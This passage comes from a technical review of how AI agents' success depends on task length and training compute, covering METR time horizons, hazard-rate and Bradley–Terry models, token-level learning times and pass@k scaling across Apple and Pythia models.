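Errors in the recorded lengths also create a mixture, because a task listed as one hour may take twenty minutes or three hours. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A rough calculation, assuming task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives an agent with a constant hazard rate an apparent k of about 0.85 if each length came from one timed attempt, and 0.77 if each came from an estimate. Many tasks have several timed attempts, which reduces these errors, so they probably explain only part of the fall in the hazard rate.

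### When length says little about difficulty

If errors accumulate over the course of a task, agents should fail more often on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each METR task from the agents' results and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of thirty-minute ones. Even with k = 0.7, the figure would be 50%. This flat stretch suggests that the kind of task mattered more than its length in this range.

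In other areas, task length predicts failure even less well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the AI systems. The average factor on the original METR suite was about 1.8. This rule was reasonable for measuring horizons, but it kept only benchmarks on which length predicts failure, so their curves cannot show how widely errors accumulate with task length. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time humans needed for a task was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of workplace tasks.

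An agent's risk of failure per minute, and therefore its half-life, also depends on whose tasks it is doing. According to Faisal, the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the 80% horizon on their real-world tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

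### Task length as a difficulty rating

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation of METR's curves. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton assumes that the hardest subtask determines whether the agent succeeds, much as the threshold explanation assumes that the hardest requirement determines whether a model can answer a question.

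The model works like a contest. Each task T has a number n_T, and each agent M has a number n_M. We draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the agent, all from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if it has the largest number overall. Since each of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the largest, the probability of success is

Q = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the length of the task, this becomes Q = 1/(1 + t/h), a logistic curve in the logarithm of length with a slope of exactly 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate competitors such as chess players, has the same form. The odds of success are h/t, so doubling a task's length halves them.

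Hilton compared the predicted slope with the slopes METR had fitted, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for AI systems and averaged 0.86. The slope for people was 0.56. Hilton points out that noise in the measured lengths would flatten the curves, which could explain why most slopes are a little below 1. METR's curves leave the slope free, while the model predicts it roughly correctly for AI systems.

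The next table compares the three formulas for an agent with a horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Hilton's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |

The last two columns are similar near the horizon but differ by a factor of three at ten hours. Testing weak agents many times on tasks far beyond their horizons would help show which formula fits better. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary* and METR's other analyses focus mainly on the middle of the curve, where results are easiest to measure but the formulas nearly agree.

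Hilton's formula is also identical to the gamma mixture with a = 1. If an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task but exponentially distributed across tasks, its success curve is the same as that of an agent whose result depends on the hardest subtask. A good fit to a logistic curve is therefore compatible with either explanation.

Hilton thinks neither model is complete. The constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, while the Bradley–Terry model leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. In reply, Ord proposed a model in which the agent must pass a series of subtasks with randomly varying success rates. If all the rates were equal, this model would reduce to the constant-hazard one, and if one subtask were much harder than the rest, it would determine the outcome. Hilton had suggested a similar combination, but doubted the data were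 precise enough to fit the extra constants.

### From task length to training compute

The same formulas also predict how success rates change with training compute, if better agents have longer horizons but curves of the same shape. Some evidence suggests that the shape stays the same. Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its k, and METR predicted held-out results best when it gave all agents the same slope. In the web version of the 2025 essay, Ord adds that if horizons at every success level double at the same rate, the hazard rate must be falling by the same factor throughout the task.

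Suppose, then, that the horizon grows as a power of training compute, h = B·C^γ, where B and γ are constants. For tasks of a fixed length t, the Weibull formula gives

−log Q = (t/B)^k log 2 / C^(γk)

This is the log-accuracy law with exponent α = γk. A constant hazard gives the same law with α = γ, but Hilton's formula gives a logistic curve in log compute. The choice between Gompertz and logistic curves for benchmarks therefore corresponds to a choice between survival curves for agents.

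The power law in compute is again missing, because METR plots horizons against release dates. The Apple group measured benchmark accuracy across a series of models trained in the same way. Measuring horizons across such a series would give γ, and researchers could then check whether γk matches the exponent measured directly on tasks of one length.

### Past errors and later ones

METR's tasks differ in so many ways that they cannot show what happens within a single attempt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler task with steps of equal difficulty. Language models were given a dictionary that matched words with numbers. At every turn, the model received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any error came from carrying out the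 steps.

If the accuracy per step is constant, small improvements in it greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and with 99.9% it can complete 693. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step declined as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the record of earlier turns with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next. Larger models also showed this effect, but it largely disappeared in models that reasoned at length before answering.

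The result is evidence against independent errors, but it points to rising hazard rates rather than Hamilton's falling ones. Both can be true, because the hazard rate can rise within each attempt while differences between tasks make the average fall. The effect of past errors could also contribute to that fall. If early errors make some attempts at a task more likely to fail soon, the attempts that remain are mostly those that started cleanly and have lower hazard rates. This requires early errors that don't end the attempt immediately, since otherwise there would be no later steps for them to affect.

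Researchers could separate these effects by running an agent many times on one long task and recording when it made the mistake that ruined each failed attempt. These times would give the hazard rate for that task without mixing in tasks of different difficulty. Comparing attempts with and without early mistakes would show how much of any change in the rate comes from the agent's own errors.

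## When individual tokens are learned

Error-decay explanations, whether for benchmark answers or for agents, assume that the chance of an error falls as a power of training compute, but do not explain why. One proposed reason is that predicting text draws on a vast number of facts and skills, a few of which come up constantly and most of which hardly ever do. If models learn the common ones first, their progress will slow as the remaining ones get rarer.

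*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the simplest form of this idea. The learner can handle any word or other feature of the examples that it has seen before, like the mechanic who can repair any fault they have seen before. If the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), the error after D examples again falls as D^(−β/(1+β)).

Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank can also give a power law. All the features rarer than 1/D then have a combined frequency of roughly 1/D, so the error falls as 1/D. In this model, a power law is therefore weak evidence that the data follow Zipf's law, and an exponent well below 1 is better evidence. A real text has only finitely many words. Hutter calculated the learning curve for the first 20,469 words of a book and found that the error followed an approximate power law but eventually fell faster.

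### Skills learned in order of frequency

Hutter's model has no limit on memory. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to networks of limited size. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. One quantum might be the ability to continue a numbered sequence. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the k-th quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(1+β). The exponents for loss follow from these assumptions in four steps.

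1. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every example that uses it. After a network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others.
2. As with the mechanic's rare faults, this combined frequency is proportional to n^(−β), so the reducible loss is too.
3. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size N, and the loss falls as N^(−β).
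4. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, it learns the n-th when D/n^(1+β) reaches a fixed level. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+β)), and the loss falls as D^(−β/(1+β)), with the same exponent as in Hutter's model.

With β = 0.5, for example, halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as much data. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

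Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with β = 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Learning time grew as the 0.81 power of rarity instead of the first power, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. That alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains some of the rest, because the loss falls faster when few remain unlearned.

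The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that smooth learning without any quanta might be a simpler explanation.

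They also looked for quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the smallest model would adjust its parameters to predict each one better. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1 + β. The models' loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 in the number of parameters, which implies 1.08 for the groups. The measured value was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test is loose. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite an exponent of 0.35 for the Chinchilla models, from a formula that allows for irreducible loss. That would imply 1.35 for the groups, which is just as compatible with the measurement.

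### Steps in the loss on single tokens

The most detailed evidence comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from June 2026 with more than 110 training runs. It compares three hypotheses about why total loss follows a power law:

- The power law comes from the training process as a whole, such as the optimisation method, the schedule or random noise.
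- The loss on each token follows a power law of its own.
- Models learn different tokens at different times, and the spread of these times produces the power law.

Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on the same tokens, in the same contexts, across three training runs with different random seeds. A token's loss typically plateaued at a high value, dropped over a short stretch of training, then plateaued at a lower value. The timing and shape of the drop were similar in all three runs. The researchers took this similarity as evidence against the first hypothesis, and the shape as evidence against the second.

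They then fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the loss on each token:

loss = ℓ + Δ[1 − σ(λ(x − τ))]

Here x is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory. The loss drops by Δ to a final value of ℓ, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. The learning time, τ, is the point at which half the drop has happened.

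The rate at which this loss falls is a pulse centred on τ, and the rate at which total loss falls is the average of all the pulses. If the pulses all have the same shape, the slope of total loss can be reconstructed by placing a copy of the average pulse at each token's learning time and adding up the copies. That slope then depends mainly on the distribution of learning times, which Wang and colleagues call the learning-time spectrum. For total loss to follow E + k/x^α, the number of tokens learned around x must fall roughly as 1/x^(1+α). With α = 0.3, ten times as much training halves the remaining reducible loss and cuts the number of tokens learned per step to about a twentieth.

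They tested the reconstruction in three sets of experiments.

| What varied | Model size | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | up to 300 billion | 3 |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion | 60 |

In all three, the spectrum was close to a power law and the reconstructed slope closely matched the real one. The method also worked for a much smaller model with different data mixtures and a different tokenizer, with R² between 0.955 and 0.988. The kind of text had much more effect on when models learned a token than on how they learned it. Models learned tokens from books and web pages early and tokens from code last. For each of seven kinds of text, the median drop was within 5% of the overall median.

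The close match is partly arithmetic. If sigmoids fit the tokens well, their average must reproduce the total loss, and if the pulses are narrow, a histogram of their centres must resemble the slope of the total loss. The main finding is that the pulses are narrow and alike, which the arithmetic does not guarantee. A single sigmoid captures only the largest drop, so these fits cannot show whether most tokens improve in several steps. Michaud and colleagues found that they do, but compared only a few separately trained models, and random differences between models could look like extra steps. Wang and colleagues have released a million token curves, which others could use to compare one-step and many-step fits.

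The repeated runs show that random noise does not determine the learning times, but they don't rule out the rest of the first hypothesis. All three runs used the same architecture, optimiser and schedule, which may influence when a model learns each token. The similar timing is evidence against learning from a single example, as in Hutter's model, at least if the data order differed between runs. The time at which a rare feature first appears varies between runs by about as much as its average. If learning takes 100 examples, the time needed to see them all varies by only about 10% of its average.

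### Changing the difficulty and the data

In ordinary text, nobody can set the difficulty of the tokens in advance, so Wang and colleagues trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with expressions of length 1 to 10. They counted only the loss on the final answer. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. They also trained a model on problems whose frequency fell as the inverse square of their length. In both cases, the model learned short expressions first, and the researchers reconstructed the slope of the loss from the spectrum.

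This is good evidence that the mix of difficulties can change the shape of the curve, since the task, model and training method stayed the same. But ten difficulty levels are too few to test a power law over a wide range. A stronger test would use many more levels and predict the exponent from their frequencies before training.

Learning times were also useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

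This gain does not show that the spectrum causes the power law, because training on what a model is ready to learn could also help under other theories. A similar experiment with the arithmetic problems is more informative about the mechanism. Giving more weight to problems that the model was about to learn let it reach the same loss 2.3 to 5.6 times faster. The model learned the problems earlier, but the pulses did not become consistently higher. The intervention therefore changed when the model learned the problems, as the third hypothesis requires.

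### Deriving the spectrum

Wang and colleagues measure the spectrum of learning times, but only sketch why it should be a power law. They imagine regularities in language arranged in levels, from common word pairs up to rare and complex patterns. With each level, the number of regularities grows by a factor a, the frequency of each falls by a factor q, and the time to learn one grows by a factor s. A model learns a token once it has learned every regularity the token depends on, much as an item's threshold compute may depend on its hardest requirement.

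The sketch needs one more step, because the number of regularities grows with each level, while the spectrum has to fall. Weighting them by how often they occur solves this. The share of occurrences at level i is then proportional to (a/q)^i, which shrinks if q is larger than a. A model reaches level i after a time proportional to s^i, so the unlearned share falls as a power of time with exponent

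α = log(q/a)/log s

For example, if each level has twice as many regularities as the one before, and each regularity is a third as common and takes three times as long to learn, α is 0.37. When s equals q, the formula gives Hutter's exponent. But nobody has measured a, q and s separately, so the formula does not predict the exponent for real text.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers another possible derivation. It assumes that a network must cross barriers to reach better solutions. If the barriers have an exponential distribution, the waiting times follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed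 features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) describes S-shaped learning curves for artificial data built from layers of rules. The amount of data at the steepest point of the curve grows exponentially with the number of layers, which supports the idea that learning times grow exponentially with level.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data-scaling exponent from measured properties of text, with no adjustable constants.

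1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−δ).
2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can use only correlations stronger than the noise, so it can look back over about D^(1/(2δ)) tokens.
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2δ)).

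They measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If δ were 1, a hundred times as much data would let a model use ten times as much preceding text, and for TinyStories the reducible loss would fall to 47% of its previous value. The exponents predicted from the measured γ and δ closely matched the loss of models trained from scratch on both datasets.

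This is the strongest derivation so far, because an independent set of learning curves could have contradicted it. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models learn tokens later when predicting them requires a longer context. The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use the tokens within reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They also estimated γ from the losses of trained models because counting every long context is impossible, though different architectures gave similar values. The theory covers training limited by data, not by model size or compute, and it still assumes two power laws in the text.

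### Power laws without a spectrum in the data

A power law can also come from the network itself. A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in an m-dimensional space, where m is the model's width. It has tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap. This is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, and Liu and colleagues argue that interference between overlapping directions makes the loss fall roughly as 1/m.

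In their small artificial network, this exponent stayed at about 1 whether feature frequencies fell with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly, and changed only when the frequencies were very unequal. With little superposition, the network did not represent rare features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the quantization model. In four families of real language models, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91. The Chinchilla models' parameters grow as about the 2.5th power of their width, so a loss inversely proportional to width would imply an exponent of 0.40 in the number of parameters, fairly close to the 0.35 that Liu and colleagues cite.

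Their theory is therefore an alternative to the quantization model as an explanation of how loss depends on model size. It does not cover data or training steps, and some of the loss must come from the layers that process the representations. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied training time in another artificial network. Without superposition, the network learned common features first and rare ones later. With superposition, it learned them all in parallel, and for much of training the loss fell roughly as 1/t, regardless of the feature frequencies. The reason for this exponent remains unknown.

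Parallel learning is hard to reconcile with the widely scattered learning times that Wang and colleagues measured. The exponent is also far from the 0.037 to 0.06 that Michaud and colleagues found for training steps in the Pythia models. Ignoring irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size, but even tripling these values would leave them well below 1.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, removed power laws from the data. They connected about 8,000 points with some 50,000 random links and trained small Transformers to predict the next point on a random walk, which was equally likely to move to any neighbour of its current point. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the curves better than exponentials did, with mean squared errors about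 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

A power law in data is not very surprising for the random walks, because if a learner estimates the probability of each move by counting, its excess loss falls as 1/D even when all moves are equally common. The experiment shows that a power law doesn't require a wide spread of frequencies in the data. But Barkeshli and colleagues found a data exponent of about 0.5 for small Transformers trained on ordinary text, so the structure of language may still explain why loss falls more slowly there. Fitting sigmoids to individual moves in the random walks would help separate the explanations. If the model learned all the moves at about the same time, the power law would have to come from gradual improvement on each one.

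### From tokens to benchmark items

Wang and colleagues studied loss on text, and their result does not yet explain benchmark accuracy. A token's learning time resembles an item's threshold compute, but how often each kind of token occurs depends on ordinary text, whereas benchmark designers choose their items. Exponents also differ between benchmarks. One spectrum shared by all benchmarks could not explain this, and neither could a single link to average text loss, so the spectrum would have to vary between tasks.

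A power-law spectrum would also explain the curve only at high accuracy. To match the log-accuracy law at lower accuracies, the items' learning times would need to follow the same Fréchet distribution as sharp compute thresholds.

The arithmetic problems are the most like a benchmark, because each answer is a single token. Accuracy rose first on short expressions and later on long ones, the same order in which the loss fell. Most benchmark answers are more complicated. A model can get much better at predicting the correct token and still give a wrong one a higher probability, and an answer with several uncertain tokens may become correct only after the model has learned all of them. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy also depends on the loss on the wrong options.

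Researchers could test the connection by taking a series of models like Apple's, in which parameters and data grow together, and recording the loss on the tokens that decide each answer. They could use these losses to estimate when each item becomes solvable, then compare the predicted accuracy curve with the real one. They could also reweight the training data so that a model learns the deciding tokens of certain items earlier. Its accuracy on those items should then rise at correspondingly lower compute, while its accuracy on unrelated items should not.

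## Training and repeated attempts together

A curve of accuracy against training compute shows only average success rates, so it can look the same for two opposite extremes. If items have sharp compute thresholds, each model's success rate on an item is either 0 or 1. At the other extreme, a model has the same success rate, Q, on every item. Extra attempts separate the two cases at once. With sharp thresholds they add nothing, and pass@k stays at Q. With equal success rates,

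pass@k = 1 − (1 − Q)^k

If Q is 50%, the first model still scores 50% after ten attempts, while the second scores 99.9%. The next table adds two intermediate cases, in which success rates follow Beta distributions with the same average of 50%. In one, most items have success rates close to 0 or 1, and in the other, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Attempts k | Sharp thresholds | Mostly near 0 or 1 (Beta, both constants 0.1) | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Equal success rates |
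|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 62% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 70% | 99% | 100% |

Two attempts per item are enough to estimate the variance of success rates across items, which equals 2Q − Q² − pass@2. When Q = 50%, the variance is 0.25 if thresholds are sharp and zero if all items have the same success rate.

Real models lie between the extremes of sharp thresholds and equal success rates. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. With sharp thresholds it would have stayed at 0.27%, and with equal success rates it would have solved practically all of them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a benchmark's average accuracy in the formula for equal rates overestimates pass@k whenever the rates differ.

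The effect of k on the compute curve also differs between the two extremes. Suppose single-attempt accuracy follows the log-accuracy law with exponent α. With sharp thresholds, the exponent stays at α however many attempts the model makes. If success rates are equal across questions, a model close to perfect accuracy fails a single attempt with a probability of about A/C^α and all k attempts with a probability of about A^k/C^(kα), so ten attempts would multiply the exponent by ten.

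### Apple's law for compute and attempts

Krajewski and colleagues measured pass@k on their two programming benchmarks at many levels of training compute. On log-log axes, −log pass@k fell roughly along a straight line as k increased, and the line was steeper for models trained with more compute. They described both patterns with one formula, in which Q now stands for pass@k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

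All the terms have plus signs, so the coefficients must be negative for the curve to fall, whereas the α in the single-attempt law is positive. At k = 1 the last two terms are zero, leaving the single-attempt law. The exponent in k is −(β + δ log C). If δ is negative, this exponent rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, without limit.

The group fitted the formula to HumanEval results from runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with at most 32 attempts. The average error was 1.1 percentage points (6.3% in relative terms) on these data and 2.8 points (7.9%) on the remaining results, which included larger models and more attempts.

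The formula follows from assuming that −log Q is a power law in k at every level of compute and a power law in compute at every k. Then log(−log Q) is a straight line in log k at fixed C and in log C at fixed k, and every formula with both properties has this form. The group's contribution is therefore the observation that δ isn't zero, which an explanation has to account for.

Some of the steepening is arithmetic. For a given average accuracy, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same success rate, which limits how steep a weak model's curve can be. The average exponent over the first 32 attempts can be at most 0.37 for a model with 1% accuracy and 1.2 for one with 10%. Curves for weak models must therefore start shallow, whatever the tail of hard items looks like. HumanEval was difficult for many of the Apple models, so their slopes at small k are not a clean measurement of the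 tail.

### Pythia models on GSM8K and MATH

A larger experiment used up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints from different stages of training. The compute behind these checkpoints varied by a factor of about 100,000. The group chose 128 problems at random from each of GSM8K and MATH, and fitted a separate curve for each k:

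−log pass@k = E + A/C^α

All three constants may change with k. As in the Apple law with a ceiling, the pass rate cannot exceed e^(−E), where E is called the irreducible error.

On GSM8K, E was about 2 for a single attempt, which implies that no amount of compute would raise these models' accuracy above 14%. E fell roughly exponentially as k increased and was practically zero by k = 100. As k increased from 1 to 10,000, the compute exponent rose from about 0.12 to 0.38.

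These results fit neither extreme well. Sharp thresholds would have left E and α unchanged. Equal success rates would have raised the exponent far more, at least at high accuracy, where it grows in proportion to k. The measured exponent only tripled while k grew by a factor of 10,000, as one might expect from a wide spread of success rates.

"Irreducible" is also a misleading name for E on GSM8K, since repeated attempts eliminate those failures in the same models. The largest Apple models solve about 62% of GSM8K on a single attempt, far above the supposed ceiling of 14%. The Pythia models need 10,000 attempts to reach about the same exponent, 0.37, that the Apple models have with one. Mathematical reasoning made up 10% of Apple's training data, so the exponent evidently depends on the training as well as on the questions.

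On MATH, E was still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64%, and the compute exponent α had reached about 0.58. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that MATH is harder and that its greater room for improvement makes the curve steeper. But the estimate of α depends on E. A higher E leaves a smaller remainder, which must fall faster to match the same data, so part of the difference between 0.58 and 0.38 may come from the different values of E. The ceiling also isn't a fixed property of the problems, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved nearly all the MATH problems it was given with the same number of attempts.

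The Pythia results allow a rough check of Apple's formula, in which one constant, δ, sets both how much the compute exponent rises with each tenfold increase in attempts and how much the exponent in k rises with each tenfold increase in compute. The first figure, from GSM8K, is about 0.06. The earlier work on repeated attempts found that the exponent in k on MATH rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, which makes the second figure about 0.08. The two figures are similar, although they come from different benchmarks and the GSM8K fits include a floor at small k.

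### Parameters, tokens and reference solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted two other laws to the same results. One has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the Apple law, plus a constant:

−log pass@k = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

It matched the data more closely than the compute law, but had a comparatively large error for the most expensive checkpoint. The group also proved how the two laws fit together. If developers divide each compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best possible way, N grows as C^(γ/(β+γ)), the two terms shrink at the same rate, and their sum is a single power law in compute with exponent

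α = βγ/(β + γ)

This rule helps with a puzzle in the Apple study, where the two-term law did not reduce to the compute law at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For LBPP, the rule combines the fitted exponents of 0.71 and 0.16 into 0.13, close to the compute law's exponent of 0.14. For GSM8K, the rule gives 0.36 and the compute law 0.37. Apple's fixed ratio was presumably close enough to the best one for the two laws to look alike.

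The third law replaces compute with the average probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions. It forecast the largest model's performance about as accurately as the other two laws did, but its constants were much steadier. They hardly changed when the group fitted the law only to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the largest model. The other laws' constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute.

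This stability is encouraging for error-decay explanations, which need a link between the loss on an answer and the chance of producing it. It is also puzzling, as the paper acknowledges, because a mathematics problem has a huge number of valid written solutions, and it is not obvious why the probability of one should predict how often a model finds any of them.

The compute law's relative error in forecasting −log pass@k levelled off at about 10% for k = 1 and k = 100, but was considerably larger for k = 10,000. The forecast of the pass rate itself may still be quite accurate at k = 10,000, since −log pass@k is small when nearly every problem is solved in at least one attempt.

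### Which mixtures make the curve steeper

A mixture of difficulties does not automatically produce Apple's interaction between compute and attempts. Suppose, as in the model from item response theory, that ability is θ = a ln C and that every item has discrimination d. The success rate on an item far above the model's ability is about e^(−d(z − θ)), where z is the item's difficulty. The model will probably solve it within k attempts if that rate is above 1/k, which means that z is below

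a ln C + (ln k)/d

Making k attempts effectively adds (ln k)/d to the model's ability. When such hard items cause most of the failures, the failure rate is roughly the share of items whose difficulty exceeds this sum. How the failure rate falls as the sum grows therefore depends on the tail of the difficulty distribution.

If the share of items harder than z falls as e^(−λz), the failure rate is proportional to

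C^(−aλ) × k^(−λ/d)

The exponent in k is then λ/d at every level of compute. More training lowers the curve without making it steeper, and δ is zero.

If difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the share falls roughly as exp(−z²/2s²). Squaring the sum of the two logarithms produces a term in log C × log k, as in Apple's formula. With d = 1 and s = 3, for example, going from 10 to 100 attempts cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.5 for a model whose ability equals the average difficulty, and by a factor of about 7 for a model three units better. The square also produces terms in (log C)² and (log k)², which Apple's formula lacks, so the straight lines that formula predicts would bend over a wide enough range.

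So a steepening curve is evidence against a purely exponential tail with equal discriminations, but not against mixtures in general. The model also predicts that, for any tail shape, multiplying compute by a fixed factor should have the same effect as multiplying attempts by another fixed factor, regardless of the starting point. Plots of pass@k against a ln C + (ln k)/d should therefore fall on one curve for all models and all large enough k. The Apple and Pythia results could already provide a first test.

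### Levi's model of training and attempts

Levi used a simplified model to derive a different relation, in which the exponent in k rises with training and then levels off. The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features. The correct output for each item is noisy, and some items are much noisier than others. The model trains on N examples, each with one noisy value. At test time, each of k attempts draws a new value from the item's distribution and succeeds if that value falls within a small tolerance of the prediction.

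1. Suppose first that training has been perfect. The noisier an item is, the thinner its values are spread, so the less often one lands inside the tolerance. The success rate is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.
2. Levi chooses a noise distribution in which the share of items with success rates below x is proportional to x^b₀ for small x. By the theorem that links the hard tail to the exponent in k, the failure rate then falls as k^(−b₀).
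3. With limited training, the prediction is slightly wrong on every item. Where the error is large compared with the noise, the values rarely land near the prediction, and an ordinary item behaves like a hard one. This gives the success rates a second tail with its own exponent, g.
4. The exponent g is inversely proportional to the average squared error of the predictions. Once there are many more examples than features, that error falls as 1/N, so g grows in proportion to N.
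5. The failure rate is a sum of two terms, one falling as k^(−b₀) and the other as k^(−g). For large k, the term that falls more slowly dominates.

The exponent in k is therefore

b = min(b₀, g)

For instance, if b₀ is 3 and g is 1 after 10,000 examples, the exponent rises to 2 with 20,000 examples and 3 with 30,000, then stays at 3. Further training still lowers the failure rate but no longer makes the curve steeper. Levi therefore recommends putting resources into training until the exponent stops rising, then into more attempts.

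The derivation of the second tail covers items with moderate noise but omits the model's items with hardly any, which are the easiest to miss with a slightly wrong prediction. Including them makes the tail heavier than any power law for very small success rates, so the formula is best taken as describing a limited range of k. Levi also measures the exponent over a limited range in practice.

### Simulations and two tests on real data

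In simulations of the regression model, the failure curves became steeper as N grew, and their slope levelled off at b₀. This confirms that the approximations work over the simulated range, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for other kinds of model.

For a first test on real data, Levi used CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories. People disagree about some pictures more than others, and this disagreement took the place of the noise. A neural network already trained on images supplied 512 features for each picture, and Levi trained only a linear regression on these features. The exponent in k again rose with the number of training examples and then levelled off.

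The noise in this test came from real people, but the task was rather artificial. The regression predicted the category's number, from 0 to 9, so a picture that half the people called a cat (3) and half called a dog (5) had an average label of 4, the number for deer. The attempts were also random numbers drawn from a bell curve with the measured variance, not human answers.

The other test used language models. Levi trained Flan-T5-small on solutions generated by the much larger Flan-T5-XL, one for each of up to 6,309 GSM8K training questions, and then sampled repeated answers from the small model. As the number of training questions increased from 10 to 6,309, the exponent in k rose and then flattened.

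This is the more relevant result because the attempts came from a language model, but the plateau has other possible explanations. The small model trained for only one pass over the data, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and learned from a teacher that makes mistakes. Any of these could have stopped its improvement before the questions' intrinsic difficulty did. Levi acknowledges that the saturation point depends on the choice of teacher and student.

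### From linear regression to language models

Levi conjectures that the exponent for language models also grows with scale and then saturates. Several steps separate this from what the model establishes.

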